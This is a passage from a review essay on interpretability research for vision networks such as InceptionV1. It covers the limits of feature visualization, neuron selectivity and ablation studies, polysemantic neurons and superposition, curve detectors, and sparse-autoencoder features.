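The functions for which the method fails completely are far simpler than any unit in InceptionV1. Even for a weighted sum of two inputs, a user who knows the minimum and maximum may be unable to predict other values. Suppose the minimum is 0, at (0, 1), and the maximum is 1, at (1, 0). The function might be the first input, or it might be 1 minus the second input. At (1, 1), these give 1 and 0 respectively.

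### From the worst case to real networks

The theorems establish that every function has a misleading counterpart, but not that training ever produces one. *Don't trust your eyes* also covers networks "trained with ERM", or empirical risk minimization, which means fitting a network to data by making its average error as small as possible. But the definition allows any data, and the proof constructs data for which the misleading function is the best fit. The proof doesn't involve photographs or the gradual adjustment of weights by which researchers train networks.

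The researchers acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, but point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn. No one yet knows how often such functions arise in practice, and finding out would require a much better theory of what training produces.

The theorems also concern error on the worst image, which may be static that no camera would record. According to the paper, similar results hold for average error, but with constants that depend on the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so the bound on average error might be too weak to matter for typical photographs.

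In the earlier experiments, people who had only synthetic references chose the right photograph more often than chance. This is consistent with the theorems, which rule out a guarantee across all functions but allow a viewer to be right about a particular unit. For each unit a viewer gets right, there is another possible unit with the same picture that the viewer would get wrong. The researchers know of no way to tell in advance which kind of unit a viewer is looking at.

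Testing the prediction on photographs can show afterwards whether it was right, though. If people keep passing such tests, trained units are more regular than arbitrary functions, and viewers are benefiting from that regularity. Experiments are needed to measure how far it extends. Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy fell with slightly less extreme photographs, which suggests that the regularity may not extend far from a unit's maximum activation.

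The same argument applies to dataset examples. Two functions can agree on a unit's top five or ten photographs and behave very differently elsewhere, so the theorems give no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images. Photographs pass the sanity check only because the check uses photographs as its standard.

Much of the evidence about curve detectors doesn't depend on extremes. The Circuits researchers sampled the function directly when they measured responses to artificial curves at many orientations or looked at photographs with moderate activations. The theorems also don't cover a researcher who reads the weights, since they assume that the user sees only the extremes. They count most against labels based largely on extremes, such as the dog-head detector's.

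### Exploring with the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for generating hypotheses, not for confirming them, and they repeat the Circuits authors' advice to combine it with other evidence. But the Circuits authors considered an optimized image with matching photographs strong evidence for the dog-head detector, whereas *Don't trust your eyes* warns that even this pairing may be unreliable. The stricter advice seems right for a label that nobody has tested in another way, and a researcher who follows it can still use the picture to decide what to test.

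The paper proposes two ways forward for the method. Researchers could stop searching for a maximum, or build networks whose units are simple enough for a maximum to be informative.

The researchers first tested the link between simplicity and interpretability on 84 InceptionV1 units for which they had human accuracy scores. For each unit, they took 20 strongly activating photographs, optimized each for 512 steps, and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. If a unit behaves almost linearly, the direction should barely change.

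Units whose optimization changed direction less in the early steps were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and accuracy (p = 0.001). The correlation weakened when the researchers included all the steps. They found no significant correlation (0.02, p = 0.86) when they instead measured how far the optimization strayed from a straight line between its first and last images. They call the evidence very preliminary. Because the result depends on the choice of measure and steps, it gives little reason yet to redesign networks.

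### Have newer methods passed the check?

The paper also recommends that anyone who proposes a new visualization method run the sanity check on it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that its developers tested this way. The method starts from a photograph instead of noise and changes it to raise a unit's activation. A penalty keeps the activations in a chosen layer close to those of the original photograph. In a photograph of an iguana, for example, the method can exaggerate whatever the network recognised.

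The developers used Pearson correlation, averaged over the layers. Conventional visualizations did badly again, which supports the original finding. The altered photographs correlated with photographs of the target category even more strongly than those photographs did with one another. This is partly a result of the method's design, which starts with a photograph and penalizes departures from that photograph's activations. When the developers removed the penalty, the images moved back towards conventional visualizations.

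The method can also mislead people even when it scores highly. When used to accentuate "school bus" in the iguana photograph, it produces features of a bus that the network had not detected there. *Feature Accentuation* therefore adds a mask showing which regions affected the unit in the original image. In a small human test on photographs unlike those that usually activate a unit most strongly, participants scored 58.4% with the altered images, 55.9% with dataset examples and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage (p = 0.021), but each score has a standard error of about five points, so the 2.5-point lead over dataset examples is hard to rely on.

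Other developers have mostly used different tests. *Sparks of Explainability* scores MACO's images on how similar they are to real ones and on whether six other classifiers recognise them. Neither score measures whether the original network processes the images the way it processes photographs.

*VITAL* doesn't report the sanity check, and the outcome isn't obvious. Instead of maximizing activations, its method matches how often each value occurs in a channel. It doesn't match where the values occur, and the original check compares locations.

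*VITAL* reports that a ResNet-50 assigned images made in the style of the 2017 method to the intended category only 21.3% of the time, compared with 99.9% for images made with the new method. It also compares the synthetic images for 90 neurons in the middle of that network with each neuron's 50 most activating photographs. The older images typically activated the neurons less than those photographs did. *Don't trust your eyes* reports the opposite for a ResNet-50, where visualizations produced much larger activations than photographs, so the settings clearly matter. But if an optimized image activates a unit less than ordinary photographs do, the optimization has failed to maximize the unit's activation.

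A 2026 proposal from Zhou and colleagues responds more directly to the problem with maxima. They use a generative model to sample from the distribution of natural images, reweighted towards those that activate a feature:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

Here *p(x)* is the probability of a natural image, *s(x)* is the activation and β sets how strongly the sampling favours high activations. In principle, the whole distribution contains much more information than a maximum. Anyone who knew *p* and *q* exactly could divide *q* by *p* and take the logarithm to recover the activation for every natural image, up to a scale and a constant. A person looking at a handful of samples can't do that, and with a large β nearly all the samples will have activations near the top of the range. The generative model also brings back the difficulty of telling which details come from the network under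 study.

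## Measurements on individual neurons

Even a perfect picture of a neuron is of limited use if the neuron is the wrong thing to interpret. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos list three assumptions that pictures of single neurons encourage: that the picture represents how the neuron behaves, that the neuron is responsible for a clearly delimited part of what the network does, and that the neuron is representative of the network. If the last assumption is wrong, the easily interpreted neurons that people publish may be exceptions.

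Leavitt and Morcos illustrate the first assumption with an example from Huszár. In the example, a neuron responds to random static. The most likely value for each pixel of the static is mid-grey, so the optimized image may be a plain grey square, even though the images that activate the neuron in practice look nothing like one.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) checked how well labels fit units in AlexNet, an older image classifier. They recorded the activations of about 5,200 units for 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly, and compared several measures of how selective a unit is.

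Precision, a common score, is the largest share of the 60 photographs that most activate a unit that belongs to a single category. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if that share was above 75%. One unit scored 98%, because 59 of its top 60 photographs showed Monarch butterflies. But the collection had 1,241 photographs of Monarchs. The other 1,182 were outside the top 60, and 72 of them didn't activate the unit at all.

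A stricter score is the share of a category's photographs that activate the unit more than any photograph outside the category does. The highest score was 8%, for a unit whose category was also Monarch butterflies.

The researchers also found the threshold at which each unit best separates one category from the rest. For the unit with 98% precision, over 99% of the photographs above this threshold showed something other than a Monarch, largely because only about one photograph in 580 was a Monarch. The unit's separation score, which is the share of Monarchs above the threshold minus the share of other photographs above it, was 0.82. So at least 82% of Monarchs and at most 18% of other photographs were above the threshold. The unit provides useful evidence about Monarchs, but "Monarch detector" is a poor description of it.

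Gale and colleagues also looked at a few units in InceptionV1 that another method had rated as detectors. A supposed bus detector in the version trained on ImageNet had a precision of 0.

These results count against labels that name a whole category, but most labels in the Circuits work don't name one. A unit that detects curves or dog heads should respond to many ImageNet categories, so it would score badly even if its label were right. The same problem affects a test in which people looked at synthetic images for AlexNet units and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. Fewer than 5% of the units in two hidden layers got a "yes" from at least 80% of participants. But the instructions were to answer "no" if the images shared only a shape or texture, so a perfect curve detector would have failed.

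The Monarch unit is still a reason to be cautious about the dog-head detector. The Monarch unit's top photographs were almost perfectly consistent, but a researcher who looked only at those would have chosen the wrong label.

### Removing a neuron

A neuron might respond reliably to one thing and still matter little to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation: they fixed a unit's activation at zero and measured how much worse the network performed. They studied a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They also calculated each unit's class selectivity:

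$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the category that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average across all other categories. The result is 0 if the unit responds equally to every category and 1 if it responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues found that removing the easily labelled, selective units did not do the most damage. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 for the digit network. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective units were also no more important than others. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units, or finding the optimal inputs for single units, may be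 misleading.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy hides the damage to individual categories. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall category by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one category.

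Some of those drops are probably due to chance, since each is the largest among 365 categories and the researchers had only 200 test photographs per category. But chance wouldn't explain why the categories that lost the most accuracy matched what the units respond to. Removing the ten units most important to a category also lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, whereas removing random units made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the drop in the worst-affected category well.

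Leavitt and Morcos object that ablation only shows what happens when a neuron is removed from a network that was trained with it. In separate experiments, which *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* summarises, they penalized class selectivity during training. The networks needed little of it, and some performed better with less. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that class selectivity may be a "red herring". But a network that could have been trained to work without bed units may still rely on the ones it has. The bedroom result is therefore more useful for explaining one particular trained network, which was the aim of the Circuits work.

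None of these experiments tests the curve detectors. Curves appear in almost every category, so a curve detector will have low class selectivity however well it detects curves. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features. Leavitt and Morcos describe a more suitable test, in which researchers would remove the neurons that respond to curves and see whether accuracy falls mainly for round objects. They would then compare the damage with that from removing a combination of neurons that represents curves.

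### Neurons and random mixtures

Any weighted mixture of neurons also gives a number for each image, so researchers can rank images by it as they do for a single neuron. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did this with random mixtures in a digit classifier and in AlexNet. The top images for a random mixture seemed to have as much in common as those for a single neuron. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

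However, the researchers judged this by looking at rows of images. People are good at finding something in common among eight or ten pictures, and the researchers had no score for comparing the two cases.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how closely individual units matched labelled concepts. They used images in which people had labelled the pixels with 1,197 concepts, such as colours, materials and objects. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the regions labelled with each concept. They counted the unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the total area the two covered.

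They then used a rotation to replace the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those units. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it and leave every classification unchanged. The number of concepts detected fell by 80%, and partial rotations produced smaller drops. If neurons were no more meaningful than random mixtures, the number should have stayed about the same.

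The measure is rough because its four per cent threshold is low and a unit that matches several concepts gets only the best-matching label. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars could therefore count as a good detector of either. In this layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. But the same rules applied before and after the rotation, so these faults can't easily explain such a large drop.

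This is much better evidence than the rows of images, and it shows that neurons are not an arbitrary choice, though not that they are the best one. Colin and colleagues later found that people recognise a common pattern more easily for well-chosen directions than for neurons, so neurons seem to be clearer than random directions but less clear than the best available ones. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found that how often neurons are clear varies widely between network designs and training sets. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) defends the systematic study of units but acknowledges that the method relies on interpretable ones emerging during training.

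### Several meanings in one neuron

Unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which *Feature Visualization* described in 2017, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues rejected the possibility that it detects some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because images optimized to activate the unit contain distinct eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

A neuron with several meanings is a serious problem for reading circuits. If it has five meanings and connects to another neuron with five, there are 25 possible connections between meanings, but all of them share the same weights. A positive weight might exist because car fronts are evidence for cars, and as a side effect it would also make cat faces excite the car neuron. A reader can't tell from the weight alone which connection is useful to the network.

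Olah and colleagues proposed superposition as an explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated features. Their main example is a car detector in the layer mixed4c, which responds to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over a number of neurons that seem to detect mainly dogs, and no neuron detects cars as cleanly. Because the network already had a clean car neuron, Olah and colleagues took the mixing to be in some sense deliberate.

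To see how this could work, suppose three neurons each respond to a different breed of dog with an activation of 1, and a car activates all three at 0.6. A later neuron can add up the three activations, subtract 1.2 and turn any negative result into zero. A car gives 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, while a single dog gives 1 − 1.2, which becomes zero. The network can also recover each breed by subtracting half of each of the other two activations, which cancels out the car, so three neurons carry four features. But two dogs of different breeds give 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, and the later neuron activates as if there were a car. Superposition therefore works only if the features that share neurons rarely appear together.

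The activation space of a layer with *n* neurons has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition, though. Suppose one neuron's activation is twice the cat signal plus the car signal, and another's is the cat signal plus twice the car signal. Both respond to cats and cars, but there are as many neurons as features, and simple arithmetic recovers both signals exactly. A network might also store information in a way that no weighted sum captures, or a neuron might track a single concept that the researcher doesn't recognise. Someone who had never heard of entropy might think that a neuron tracking it responded to two unrelated things, heat and the mixing of gases.

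Rotating the layer's activations would be enough to separate the features if they were merely misaligned with the neurons, but no rotation can separate them under superposition, because there are more features than dimensions.

The first claim in *Zoom In* is about directions, so polysemantic neurons count more against reading neurons one at a time than against the claim itself. Without a way to find the right directions, however, a defender could explain away any confusing neuron by saying that the feature must lie in some other direction, and it would be hard to say what evidence could count against the claim.

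### How far the curve detectors go

The work on curve detectors is the best reply to these criticisms, because it rests on much more than the photographs that activate each unit most strongly. Olah and colleagues report that the units respond most strongly to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. They respond slightly more if there are perpendicular lines along the curve, and more if its two sides differ in colour. So "curve detector" is a simplification with known exceptions.

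The weights also fit the label. Each curve detector takes most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The weights from a simpler detector with the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, in which the positive values lie along a curve. The later unit therefore responds more strongly when the earlier one detects short pieces running in the right direction at points along that curve. Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights, so they suppress the response.

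The handmade copy of this circuit in *Curve Circuits* approximates the original's responses to artificial curves but is less robust to changes in colour and texture. The original has many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues don't understand, and some of these may explain the difference.

For the curve detectors, the evidence largely answers the concern that a picture misrepresents the neuron's behaviour. It can't show that these neurons are typical, and they are easy to study for several reasons. Curves are easy to draw, so a researcher can test thousands of variations. The units differ mainly in orientation, so one explanation covers all ten. They are also in an early layer, with few steps between them and the pixels. A dog-head detector has none of these advantages. The methods should work on other units with enough effort, but the success of the curve label doesn't show that labels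 for other units are accurate.

### Replacing neurons with learned features

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the same network with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that searches for useful directions. It approximates a layer's activations *x* as a sum:

$$x \simeq b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each *d_i* is a direction, *f_i(x)* is how strongly that feature is present, and *b* is a constant. For the layer with the curve detectors, Gorton allowed eight times as many features as neurons in the part under study. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes large values of *f_i*, so the autoencoder tends to use only a few features at a time.

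Gorton found curve features that closely match the known neurons, and others that respond to orientations for which no neuron exists. *Zoom In* had described the original family of curve neurons as covering the full range of orientations. Looking at neurons one at a time had therefore missed some features, even in the best-studied part of the network. Gorton tested the new features with the same kind of artificial curves that *Curve Detectors* used, so this result doesn't depend on interpreting images.

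The autoencoder also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. It produced a feature for each orientation, plus a third that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two strengthened. This suggests that the mixed feature was a flaw in the autoencoder. It also means that what counts as a feature depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

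Gorton describes these results as examples and doesn't claim to have tested the general trend systematically. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the approach to layers mixed4a to mixed4e, where polysemantic neurons had been a bigger obstacle, using an autoencoder that keeps only the 32 strongest features at each position. Bozoukov found features for animals facing left or right, parts of animals, and specific kinds of dog, but didn't measure whether these features are easier to interpret than neurons. The optimized images for these layers were often so abstract that Bozoukov used photographs to make sense of them. Autoencoders therefore offer a better candidate for the unit of analysis, but researchers still have to label the features they find, partly by looking at pictures.

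*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that work on mechanisms now comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard because it more often makes claims that an experiment could disprove. It argues that explanations good enough to fix a network's faults would also need a stable unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on it, and clear criteria for success. A feature that changes with the autoencoder's penalty doesn't yet look like a stable unit.

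Olah and others have since extended the search for features to language models at the AI company Anthropic. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly, Olah and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Bozoukov notes that only 12 million of the 34 million features in one of these autoencoders were in real use, and that the rest rarely or never activated.
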